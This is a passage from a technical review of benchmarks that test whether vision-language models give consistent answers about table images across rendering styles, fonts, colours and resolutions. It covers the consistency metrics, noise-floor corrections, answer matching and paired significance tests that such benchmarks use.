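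A very high score on randomly mixed styles is therefore evidence of consistency, but only for the styles in the mix. None of the four earlier benchmarks supports this inference well, because each table's style depends largely on its source. MMTab also leaves out many of the images that users send. Scripts produced all of its table images, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that tables in everyday use can be blurred, handwritten or incomplete.

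### Models trained on the benchmark's own style

A model may also do well on a benchmark because it trained on images in the same style. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in *TABLET*, which trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plain renderings only and another on a set in which original screenshots replaced the Wikipedia renderings. Both sets had 238,980 examples. A third copy trained on a larger mixture. *TABLET* then tested all three copies, and the model without this training, on both kinds of image. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format and allowed other text around it.

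Each cell in the table below shows the score on plain renderings, then the score on the original look. The first three tests report accuracy in per cent. HiTab uses F1, which can give partial credit.

| Training images | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact | InfoTabs | HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.7 → 50.8 | 70.4 → 59.4 | 69.1 → 64.5 | 11.1 → 2.5 |
| Plain renderings | 58.3 → 56.4 | 63.1 → 65.5 | 52.4 → 51.8 | 33.5 → 16.0 |
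| Original look | 58.5 → 56.2 | 62.1 → 63.7 | 51.4 → 48.7 | 35.1 → 24.7 |
| Mixture | 58.9 → 56.5 | 68.2 → 70.0 | 60.3 → 55.5 | 38.5 → 26.9 |

The untrained model lost between 4.6 and 11.0 points of accuracy on the original look, averaging 7.5 over the three tests. The paper's headline figure is much larger, a drop of 28.9 percentage points. The paper reports that training on plain renderings reduced this drop to 22.35 points, while training on the original look reduced it to 6.63.

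These figures are relative changes, not percentage points. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, they are averaged first within each type of metric and then across the three types. HiTab is the only test scored with F1, so it makes up a third of the result. The untrained model's fall from 11.1 to 2.5 on HiTab is a relative loss of 77%, which contributes about 26 of the 28.9. The paper's main results give the same model a score of 31.2 on HiTab, so the very low scores in this experiment may depend on the test setup.

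The evidence for a training-style mismatch is mixed across individual tests. On HiTab, the copy trained on plain renderings lost 17.5 points when it saw the original look, while the copy trained on the original look lost 10.4. The pattern was similar on WikiBio, where models write short biographies and the score measures overlap with a reference text. The first copy scored 6.5 points lower on the original look than on plain renderings, and the second scored 1.9 points higher.

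On WikiTableQuestions, however, the two copies lost about the same amount (1.9 and 2.3 points), and on TabFact both did slightly better on the original look. So training on one style appears to hurt performance on another for some kinds of table, but this experiment doesn't support a general rule.

Two details of the method also limit the conclusion. Because of the 70% threshold, an original screenshot and its plain rendering may differ in content as well as appearance. Training limited images to 50,176 pixels, the area of a 224 × 224 square, far fewer than current services accept. A newer model that receives sharper images could respond differently to a change of style.

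Even so, the untrained model's results illustrate the problem with a fixed rendering. A benchmark with only the plain images would have put the model's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions at 57.7% and would not have shown that accuracy was about seven points lower for tables as they appear on the web.

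## How consistency is scored

A consistency test produces a grid of answers, with a row for each question and a column for each variant. Existing scores reduce this grid to one number in different ways and can rank the same models differently. Let N be the number of questions and K the number of variants. Let y(q, v) be the model's answer to question q on variant v, and let c(q, v) be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

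Suppose a tester gives two models four questions, each in four variants. A steady model gets questions 1 and 2 right on every variant and questions 3 and 4 wrong on every variant. A shifting model also gets two questions right on each variant, but not always the same two:

| Shifting model | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
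| Question 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Question 3 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right |

### Scores that use the correct answer

Per-condition accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly on one variant:

A(v) = (1/N) × Σ_q c(q, v)

With the web image as the baseline, the drop in accuracy for variant v is A(web) − A(v). Both models score 50% on all four variants, so every drop is zero. The drop compares only overall accuracy, so a question that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right.

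The all-correct rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly on every variant:

C = (1/N) × Σ_q [c(q, 1) × c(q, 2) × … × c(q, K)]

The steady model scores 50% and the shifting model 0%. *WildDoc* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of photographed documents, uses this rate with four photos per document and calls it the "consistency score". One wrong answer out of four lowers the score as much as four wrong answers, so a low rate can come from a model whose answers change between photos or from one that is often wrong on all of them. Readers also need the average accuracy to tell which.

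Van Sprang and colleagues try to exclude questions a model simply can't answer. They take the questions it answers correctly in at least one of three forms (text, image and mixed) and calculate the share it doesn't answer correctly in all three. With chain of thought, the small model Phi-4 solved 85.9% of a set of mathematics word problems in at least one form and 36.7% in all three. The difference is 49.2% of the set, or 57% of the problems it solved in at least one form. Because the score is divided by the number of questions each model solves in at least one form, two models with the same number of inconsistently answered questions can get different scores.

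### Scores that compare the answers with each other

Agreement scores do not need a correct answer. Modal agreement finds the most common answer to each question and measures its share of the variants:

M = (1/N) × Σ_q [largest number of identical answers to q] / K

Pairwise agreement takes every pair of variants and measures how often the two answers match. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs for each question:

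P = (1/N) × Σ_q [number of matching pairs for q] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The flip rate is the share of questions whose K answers are not all the same. With two variants, it equals 1 − P.

All three depend on whether the model repeats its wrong answers. The steady model might give the same wrong answer to question 3 every time, or a different one each time. The next table shows both cases, assuming that the shifting model always gives the same wrong answer to a given question.

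| Score | Steady model, same wrong answers | Steady model, changing wrong answers | Shifting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each variant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All-correct rate | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Modal agreement | 100% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The all-correct rate misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which agreement scores detect. But a model that wrongly answers 455 to every picture of the branch table gets a perfect agreement score. Data is needed to determine whether agreement is still a useful sign of correctness.

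### How the number of variants changes the scores

Modal agreement is biased upward when there are few variants. With one variant it is always 100%, and with two it is at least 50%, because two different answers each make up half the total. More generally, the most common answer is identified from the same results used to compute the score, so an answer that happened to come up more often than usual is more likely to be chosen.

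Khanbayov and Kurban prove this for styles drawn independently at random and give an example. Suppose that across all possible styles, a model gives one answer with probability 0.5, two others with probability 0.2 each, and a fourth with probability 0.1. The most common answer's true share is 50%, but the expected modal agreement is 67% with two variants and 54% with eight.

Pairwise agreement does not have this bias because it doesn't depend on which answer is most common. Any pair matches with probability 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34. Adding variants adds more pairs with the same chance of matching, so the expected score stays at 34%. Pairwise agreement measures something different from the top answer's share, and always lies between that share and its square.

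The flip rate and the all-correct rate also change with K, and faster. For the same example, with the most common answer as the correct one, the expected values are:

| Variants | Modal agreement | Pairwise agreement | Chance of at least one flip | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 34% | 66% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 34% | 93% | 6% |
| 8 | 54% | 34% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The share of tables with at least one changed answer tends to rise with the number of variants tested, so a flip rate over ten variants cannot be compared with one over four. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) gives an example from multiple-choice questions about ordinary images, not tables. Adding text on top of the image changed Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct's answer in 19.2% of the altered images. 23.9% of the original images had at least one such change, and 37.6% had at least one change across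 all types of alteration. The figure rose because each count gave the model more chances to change its answer, not because the model became less stable.

The same effect may partly explain a difference in van Sprang and colleagues' results. With chain of thought, GPT-5-mini's agreement was 90.7% across the three forms but 67.6% in a second set with ten image versions of each question. The second set also used smaller text and a narrower selection of questions, so the difference cannot be attributed to K alone.

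### What published averages leave open

Yang and colleagues report GPT-5.4's accuracy on each of TableVista's ten variants, but not how often it gave the same answer to two variants of the same question. With direct output, the model scored 73.6% on the Web images (about 2,208 of 3,000 correct) and 72.2% on the LaTeX images (about 2,166 of 3,000).

Given GPT-5.4's accuracy in each style, correctness could have changed on anywhere from 1.4% to 54.2% of the questions. The change is smallest if the model got the same 2,166 questions right in both styles, plus another 42 on the Web images only. It is largest, at 1,626 questions, if the 792 questions it got wrong on the Web images and the 834 it got wrong on the LaTeX images don't overlap.

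The true figure is probably well inside this range. If correctness in one style were independent of correctness in the other, it would change on 39.5% of the questions. But some questions are harder than others in any style. On the Web images, GPT-5.4 scored 93.6% on questions labelled easy and 47.0% on those labelled hard. The model should therefore get more questions right in both styles than chance would predict, which would put the share of changes below 39.5%. The averages are not enough to calculate how far below.

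With more variants, the averages constrain the all-correct rate even less. GPT-5.4 scored between 71.9% and 73.6% on the four clean styles, so its all-correct rate across them could be at most 71.9%. It could also be as low as zero, because the error rates on the four styles add up to more than 100%. Yang and colleagues describe the models as remarkably consistent across these styles, but their figures support this only for average accuracy.

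High average accuracy narrows the range of possible all-correct rates. With chain of thought, GPT-5.4's error rate averaged 4.4% over the ten variants. At most 10 × 4.4% = 44% of questions can therefore have any errors, so the all-correct rate must be at least 56%.

Ahsan and colleagues also report only averages for each format. In TABVERSE, with no worked examples in the prompt, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scored 65.43% (458 of 700 questions) both on images drawn from HTML and on images drawn from Markdown. The model could have answered the same 458 questions correctly each time, or its answers could have switched between right and wrong on as many as 484 questions, 69% of the set.

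If a benchmark publishes the all-correct rate as well as the average, a reader can work out much tighter limits. Let A be the mean accuracy over all K variants, C the all-correct rate, and m the share of questions the model gets right on some variants but not all. The derivation is short:

1. The average number of correct answers per question is A × K.
2. Questions that are right on every variant contribute C × K of this, and questions that are always wrong contribute nothing.
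3. The rest, (A − C) × K, must come from the mixed questions.
4. Each mixed question contributes at least 1 correct answer and at most K − 1, so m ≤ (A − C) × K ≤ m × (K − 1).

Mixed questions also cannot overlap with the always-right ones, so m cannot exceed 1 − C. Together these give:

(A − C) × K/(K − 1) ≤ m ≤ the smaller of (A − C) × K and 1 − C

For the steady model, A and C are equal and m is zero. For the shifting model, A is 50% and C is 0%, so at least two thirds of the questions must be mixed, and in fact all of them are.

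Suppose a model averages 65% on four photos of each table and has an all-correct rate of 40%, close to the figures Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on photographed tables. Then the model answered between 33% and 60% of the questions correctly on some photos and incorrectly on others. This calculation requires the average and the all-correct rate to use the same rule for a correct answer, so it does not apply directly to WildDoc's general documents, where the average gives partial credit for near-matches in spelling.

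### Asking about the same image again

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a model can change its answer to the same image mainly because its tokens can be chosen at random. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. At a sampling temperature of zero, software picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities.

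Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and the table's appearance doesn't affect that chance. Given two images of the same table, it will answer correctly for exactly one of them 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Over four images, its all-correct rate will be only 66% (0.9⁴).

Yang and colleagues ran most models at the temperature their makers recommend: 1.0 for the Gemma models, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6; 0.7 for Qwen3-VL; 0.6 for Llama 4; and zero for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. GPT-5.4 used the provider's default. This is a sensible way to estimate the accuracy users would get, and much of the randomness averages out over 3,000 questions. But flip rates calculated from the same runs could make Gemma 4 look less stable than Qwen2.5-VL just because of its higher temperature.

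Setting every model's temperature to zero would not fully solve the problem. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users cannot set it for GPT-5. Even at zero, a model's output can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. With software designed to remove the effect, all 1,000 were identical. Short table answers have less room to vary than long completions, so they may change much less often.

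At temperature zero, a flip also depends only on which answer is most likely, not on how much the probabilities change. Suppose a model gives 430 with probability 0.51 on a web page and 0.49 on a spreadsheet, and otherwise answers 455. This tiny difference produces a flip every time. If the probability instead falls from 0.95 to 0.55, there is no flip, even though the model is much less reliable on the spreadsheet.

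A better approach is to measure the noise floor, the rate of flips when the tester asks the identical question about the identical image again. Let p(a) and r(a) be the probabilities that the model gives answer a to the web page and to the spreadsheet. The tester measures how often answers to the two different images disagree, then subtracts the average disagreement between repeats of each image. The result is:

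excess disagreement = ½ × Σ_a [p(a) − r(a)]²

The excess disagreement is zero only if the model is equally likely to give each answer to both images. Suppose it gives the correct answer, 430, with probability 0.9 on the web page and 0.6 on the spreadsheet, and otherwise answers 455. Answers to the two images disagree 42% of the time. Repeated answers to the same image disagree 18% of the time for the web page and 48% for the spreadsheet, an average of 33%. The excess is therefore 9 percentage points, although accuracy has fallen by 30 points. A tester should report both the excess and the drop in accuracy, since the excess alone makes the harm look small. The 42% figure greatly overstates how sensitive the model is to appearance, because much of that disagreement occurs even when the image stays the same.

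Khanbayov and Kurban subtract a slightly different baseline in their study of charts. To isolate the effect of the plotting library, they compare pairs of images drawn with different libraries against pairs drawn with the same one. Images in the same-library pairs can still differ in colour, font or size, so the baseline is suitable for measuring how much the library matters compared with everything else, but it is not a noise floor in the sense used here.

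Neither TableVista nor TABVERSE reports a noise floor, but an older benchmark, *MM-R³*, does. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) restyled 1,332 photos of landmarks and indoor scenes in four ways, including greyscale and a mosaic effect, and asked models to describe each place in two sentences. They counted a response as accurate if it contained the reference label. To measure consistency, they used software to rate how similar pairs of responses were, and counted a pair as consistent if it scored above 0.7. They also asked each model about the same image four times to measure the noise floor.

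| Model | Accuracy on restyled photos | Consistency, same image repeated | Consistency, different styles | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 13.0% | 100% | 38.4% | 61.6 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 12.9% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 25.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 9.0% | 53.5% | 26.3% | 27.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.3% | 77.3% | 23.1% | 54.2 |

BLIP-2 and MoE-LLaVA had almost the same accuracy, but MoE-LLaVA was nearly twice as consistent across styles. mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL-Chat were about equally inconsistent across styles, but in the repeats mPLUG-Owl2 often changed its description of an unchanged photo, so restyling accounted for much less of its inconsistency than of Qwen-VL-Chat's.

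All four models are long obsolete, and a two-sentence description can vary in many more ways than a number from a table. Some of the changes in the descriptions may also have been justified, because people judged only 86% of a sample of 300 restyled photos to have kept their meaning. The results are therefore evidence that accuracy and consistency can differ, but not a guide to how current models read tables.

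### Deciding whether two answers match

A change in wording can be mistaken for a change in the answer. TableVista uses GPT-5-mini to judge answers that fail exact match. GPT-5-mini receives the question, the reference and the model's answer, and replies yes or no. Its instructions allow differences in case, abbreviation and minor formatting, as well as correct additions such as units, so "713 thousand shares" matches "713". They also say not to accept a number that merely contains the right one, such as 20 for 2 or 13.5 for 13. A rule like Chou and colleagues', which accepts any response containing the reference, would accept both.

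The judge can also make errors, and these affect models that phrase their answers loosely more than models that reply with a bare number. An error does little harm to a consistency score if the judge repeats it on every variant. But if a model writes "South" for one image and "the southern branch" for another, the judge might accept only one of them. If the judge independently misjudged just 1% of answers, about 10% of questions would have at least one error across ten variants. Yang and colleagues do not publish an error rate for the judge.

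Van Sprang and colleagues score more strictly, counting any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. A model that reads a blurred image correctly but answers in the wrong format will therefore appear to have failed because of the blur.

TableVista's judge compares each answer with the reference answer, which is enough to calculate accuracy and the all-correct rate. To calculate agreement, a tester also has to compare wrong answers with each other, so that "455" and "455 orders" count as the same mistake.

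Some flips come from ambiguous questions. The number of rows in a table, for example, depends on whether the header counts. TABVERSE includes structural tests of this kind, and Ahsan and colleagues ran them with and without stating the convention. Stating it raised GPT-5.2's exact-match score on images by 83.8 percentage points on the task of finding a table's first cell. If the prompt leaves the convention open, a model could switch between two defensible answers when the style changes, and the scoring would count the switch as a failure to read the table.

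Numeric tolerance can hide real flips. Khanbayov and Kurban accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, which is reasonable for a chart because the reader has to estimate heights against an axis. In the branch table, that tolerance would count anything from 408.5 to 451.5 as a match for 430, including 412, North's figure for 2024, which is from the wrong row and the wrong year. A table gives exact numbers, so a lookup question needs no tolerance, and a calculated answer needs only enough to cover rounding.

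Tolerance also makes agreement harder to define. If a model answers 410, 430 and 450, the first and last are each within 5% of 430 but not of each other. Khanbayov and Kurban's modal score for numbers measures distance from the median, so it would give 100% agreement, while pairwise agreement would be 67%. Their paper is inconsistent about the effect of tolerance. In one passage, they report that the choice of tolerance affected the size of the results and, for one model, their direction, but in another they say they never varied it.

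### Testing whether a difference is real

Even with a good matching rule, a drop of a point or two may be due to chance. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

To reduce this noise, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking each question several times and averaging the marks. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between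 questions.

When a model answers directly, without writing out its reasoning first, a tester can sometimes avoid sampling. Miller suggests reading the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, if the service provides it. In a consistency test, a single run on each image would then be enough to detect a fall in that probability from, say, 0.95 to 0.55. The method does not work with chain of thought, because the final answer depends on the reasoning that the model happens to write.

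The comparison should also be paired, which means analysing the difference on each question and not only the difference between two averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With scores treated as independent, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeats as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same calculation applies to one model and two table styles, and the gain may be larger because one model's results in two styles are probably more alike than two models' results.

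McNemar's test, which Khanbayov and Kurban use, is a simple paired test for right-or-wrong marks. Let b be the number of questions that are right only in the first style and d the number that are right only in the second. If style makes no difference to accuracy, b and d should be about equal. The test statistic is:

(b − d)² / (b + d)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For GPT-5.4 on the Web and LaTeX images, b − d is 42, but the published averages don't determine b + d, which could be anything from 42 to 1,626. The statistic is therefore between 42, which would be very strong evidence of a drop, and 1.1, which would not be significant. The drop of 1.4 points is significant only if correctness changed on fewer than about 460 questions, or 15% of the total.

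McNemar's test detects a change in accuracy, not inconsistency. If 800 questions went from right to wrong and another 800 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero, so a tester also has to report the number of changes, b + d. With more than two styles, a repeated-measures analysis of variance can test for a change in accuracy. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes this analysis for several models answering the same questions and shows that it reduces to the ordinary paired test when there are two models.

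Error bars also have to account for answers being grouped by question. The standard error of GPT-5.4's 72.1% average would be 0.26 percentage points if its answers to TableVista's 30,000 images were independent, and 0.82 points if it always got all ten variants of a question right or all ten wrong. The right figure lies in between and depends on how consistent the model is.

Questions about the same table form groups as well, because one misread header can spoil several answers. TABVERSE's 700 questions, for example, refer to 629 tables. Miller's formula adds a term for how answers within a group move together:

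SE² (grouped) = SE² (ungrouped) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here n is the number of answers, s_i is the mark for answer i, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Confidence intervals for the all-correct rate and the agreement scores are easier to calculate by resampling. The tester draws tables at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all the questions, variants and repeats for each table drawn. The tester then recalculates the score, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with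 paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also runs the full procedure on two samples from one unchanged model, where any difference the procedure detects must be a false alarm.

A non-significant drop is not enough to conclude that a model is stable. The same paper sets limits in advance on how large a difference can be and still count as no difference. Suppose a tester decides that a drop of up to 2 points doesn't matter. If GPT-5.4's correctness changed on 39.5% of questions between the Web and LaTeX images, the 95% interval for its drop would run from about −1 to +4 points. Because that interval includes both zero and drops larger than 2 points, the result would establish neither a drop nor stability.

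## Changing the rendering style: web page, LaTeX, spreadsheet, fonts and colours

In TableVista, moving a clean table from one rendering style to another changed average accuracy by a few points at most. Yang and colleagues showed 29 models the same 3,000 questions in four styles and asked for direct output. These are the scores, in per cent, for some of the steadiest and least steady models:

| Model | Web | LaTeX | Excel | Custom | Highest minus lowest |
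|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55.2 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 44.4 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 45.4 | 2.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 34.7 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 28.0 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 3.5 |

Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, had the widest spread of the 29 models. The median spread was 1.4 points. No style was best for every model. Gemma-4-31B did best on LaTeX images, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B did best on the Custom themes.

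Each model is about equally accurate in all four styles when given a clean table and asked for only the answer. Yang and colleagues call this "remarkable consistency" and infer that current models have learned to cope with varied designs and fonts, which is a broader claim than the scores support. Even with similar average scores, GPT-5.4 could have answered up to 54% of questions correctly in one style and incorrectly in the other when the table changed between Web and LaTeX.

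### Small differences between the four styles

The spreadsheet style may be slightly harder than the others. Averaged over the 29 models, accuracy was 40.1% on Web images, 39.8% on Custom, 39.7% on LaTeX and 39.4% on Excel. Twenty-three models scored lower on Excel than on Web, five scored higher and one scored the same.

Such an uneven split would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but they all answered the same questions from the same images, and many belong to the same families. The average difference of 0.8 points is about 23 questions out of 3,000. A few dozen cramped Excel images could therefore have caused it, even if the models have no general weakness on spreadsheets.

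Random sampling probably explains part of the remaining spread. If a model had either a 90% or a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the style, its highest and lowest scores over four runs of 3,000 questions would still differ by about 1.1 points on average. The ten models that Yang and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1.0 had an average spread of 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the twelve they ran at zero. The two groups contain different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

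Even the result for Gemma-4-E4B is hard to interpret. It answered about 897 questions correctly on LaTeX images and 792 on Custom images. McNemar's statistic for that pair is at least 6.5, regardless of how the errors were distributed. That would be significant if this were the only planned comparison, but 29 models and six pairs of styles give 174 comparisons, and the largest statistic among them would probably reach 6.5 by chance.

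The Custom score averages over ten themes, so it could also hide a difficult one. If each theme covers about 300 questions and one theme lowers accuracy by 10 points, the Custom average falls by only 1 point. Scores for each theme would show whether GPT-5.4, at 72.0%, has slight difficulty with all ten themes or serious difficulty with one.

Direct output may also hide some of the effect of style. A change of style cannot lower a model's score on questions it already gets wrong, and without written reasoning GPT-5.4 got more than half of the hard questions wrong even on Web images. With chain of thought, it gets nearly everything right, so a misread digit is more likely to decide whether an answer is correct. Yang and colleagues report chain-of-thought scores only as averages over all ten variants, so it is unclear whether style matters more or less when the model writes out its reasoning.

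### Nearly identical images in TABVERSE

The images in TABVERSE differ less than those in TableVista, because Ahsan and colleagues standardized the font size, padding and width of the HTML, LaTeX and Markdown versions. They limited the length of the output and used greedy decoding, which means a temperature of zero. The scores on the 700 questions, for images and for source text, are exact-match accuracy in per cent, without worked examples:

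| Model | Image from HTML | Image from LaTeX | Image from Markdown | HTML text | LaTeX text | Markdown text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 58.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 65.4 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 52.1 | 53.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B-Instruct | 44.4 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 35.4 | 36.6 |

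GPT-5.2, Gemini and Qwen varied by less than 2 points across the three images. Ministral varied by 5.3 points, the most of the 13 vision-language models, and gave 37 fewer correct answers on LaTeX images than on HTML images. This drop is probably not due to chance. It would be statistically significant if fewer than about 356 questions switched between right and wrong, and only about 340 would have switched even if Ministral's successes on the two images were unrelated. Some caution is needed because this is the largest difference among many comparisons.

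Even if the drop in Ministral's score on LaTeX images is real, the model may have read the images correctly but phrased its answers differently, which exact match would count as wrong. Unlike Qwen, Ministral also scored higher on all three kinds of image than on the corresponding text, so a model's score on source text is not a reliable upper limit for its score on images.

The choice of format mattered more for text than for images in ten of the 13 models, as measured by the gap between the best and worst format. The gap was larger for images in the other three, which include GPT-5.2 and Ministral. One plausible reason for the overall pattern is that a model reading text has to work around markup, such as LaTeX commands and separators, which disappears when the table is rendered as an image.

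#### How the difficulty labels affect the scores

The scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini need separate treatment because Ahsan and colleagues used these two models to choose the questions. The models made six attempts at each question between them, with one point for each correct answer. The 350 questions with 0 to 3 points were classed as hard, and the 350 with 4 to 6 points as easy.

This rule limits the two models' combined average on images before the final test. If every hard question had 0 points and every easy one had 4, the average would be (0 + 4)/12, or 33%. If every hard question had 3 points and every easy one had 6, it would be (3 + 6)/12, or 75%. If the models answered the same way in the final test as they did during labelling, which greedy decoding makes likely, their average had to fall between 33% and 75%, and it was 60%.

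Neither model's score is therefore a good estimate of its accuracy on ordinary tables. Choosing half of the questions based on the two models' failures also probably lowers their scores more than Qwen's or Ministral's, which would make their lead look smaller than it is.

The labels don't favour any format, because a correct answer earned one point whichever image it came from. But they may make the two models look less consistent than they would on the full collection. If both models answer most questions in the full collection correctly from all three images, a set that is only half easy contains a smaller share of those questions and a larger share of ones where the answer depends on the image.

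#### When the image changes the form of the answer

In TABVERSE's tests of table structure, one result depended strongly on the format used to render the image. When asked for a table's size, GPT-5.2 gave the correct numbers of rows and columns for 32.9% of images rendered from HTML, 57.7% from LaTeX and 80.3% from Markdown.

GPT-5.2 can count the rows and columns in most HTML images, so an inability to count them doesn't explain its low score when asked for both together. When asked about them separately, it gave the right number of rows for 78.4% of the images and the right number of columns for 98.1%. It must have got both right for at least 76.5%, more than twice its score on the combined question. The model may have applied a different rule for counting the header, or put the two numbers in the wrong form, but the published averages don't identify the cause.

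Gemini showed a similar problem when Ahsan and colleagues asked models to turn a table image back into source code. It produced usable HTML from 91% of the Markdown images but only 6% of the HTML images. The change of image triggered a failure in writing HTML, not in reading the table. When asked for Markdown instead, Gemini produced usable output from 99% of the HTML images and reproduced the cell contents with a score of 0.94 out of 1.

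Both cases are inconsistencies for a user, whose software might reject the output, but they are poor evidence that one style is harder to read than another.

### Fonts and colours

Each rendering style changes many features at once, so a difference in results between Web and Excel can't be traced to any one feature, such as the font, the colours or the grid. Two benchmarks change these features more selectively, but they use written questions instead of tables.

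Van Sprang and colleagues introduce two benchmarks, REST and REST+. REST compares a model's answers when the same question is given as text, as an image, or as a mix of the two. Of 15 models, GPT-5-mini with chain of thought had the highest agreement rate, at 90.7%, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had the lowest, at 6.6%. REST+ has 1,085 exam questions, each rendered in nine combinations of three fonts and three resolutions, plus one coloured version.

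The three fonts were DejaVu Sans, Courier New and one that the paper calls only "Cursive". For most models, accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points between fonts. Phi-3.5, a small model, had the largest difference, 5.3 points between DejaVu Sans and Courier New.

Handwriting-style text did matter in *VISTA-Bench*. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 68.5% on general-knowledge questions rendered in Arial and 64.5% when they were rendered at the same size in Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. The benchmark's prompts generally asked for the answer directly.

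The full benchmark shows a similar pattern for a stronger model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Its accuracy was 3.1 points lower on images than on text overall, but 9.2 points lower for questions in Brush Script. Brush Script appears in 479 of the 1,500 questions, so the average gap for the other three fonts, all standard typefaces, must have been about 0.2 points. The published set gives each question just one font, so the gaps for different fonts come from different questions. Comparing image and text accuracy on the same questions within each font removes much of that problem, though some questions may be affected more than others by any font.

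Sun and colleagues attributed such conflicting results to the difference between measuring accuracy and measuring consistency. This cannot be the whole explanation, because van Sprang and colleagues compared accuracy between fonts too. A better explanation is that van Sprang and colleagues generally analysed only the questions that a model had transcribed correctly, which would remove most of the errors that a difficult font causes. The unnamed cursive font may also have been easier to read than Brush Script.

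The results for colour are more surprising and less certain. At the highest resolution, most models in REST+ were more accurate with coloured text than with black, and red and yellow often helped most. Several models improved by more than 5% in relative terms. Yellow text on a white background is hard for people to read, so the benefit, if real, needs an explanation.

However, the samples were small. Van Sprang and colleagues assigned six colours to the questions in rotation, so each colour appeared on only about 181 questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, a 5% relative gain is 4 percentage points, or about seven questions. The effect of colour is worth testing again, but this result is too weak to justify recolouring a table before sending it to a model.

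### Text size, resolution and margins

Resolution had a much clearer effect than font. For each resolution, in dots per inch (DPI), the table shows how often a model gave the same answer throughout, followed by the share of images it transcribed perfectly. Both figures are percentages across all questions, with chain-of-thought prompts.

| Model | 50 DPI | 100 DPI | 200 DPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 71.5 / 89.6 | 82.7 / 95.9 | 83.6 / 97.1 |
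| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.6 / 57.4 | 74.4 / 92.2 | 76.3 / 94.3 |
| InternVL3-14B | 75.3 / 88.9 | 79.0 / 89.1 | 79.9 / 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.6 / 95.1 | 70.4 / 96.2 | 70.9 / 96.3 |

People could read the 50 DPI images, but Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57.4% of them without an error, and its agreement rate was about 21 points lower than at 100 DPI. Going from 100 to 200 DPI made little difference to any of the four models, which suggests that extra pixels help only until the characters are clear.

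Misread characters explain much of Haiku's inconsistency. Its agreement rate across all ten variants was 45.8% on all questions and 65.7% on those it had transcribed correctly. For GPT-5-mini, the rates were 64.8% and 67.6%, so most of its changed answers must have had other causes. These could include ordinary variation between runs, because van Sprang and colleagues could not set the model's temperature to zero.

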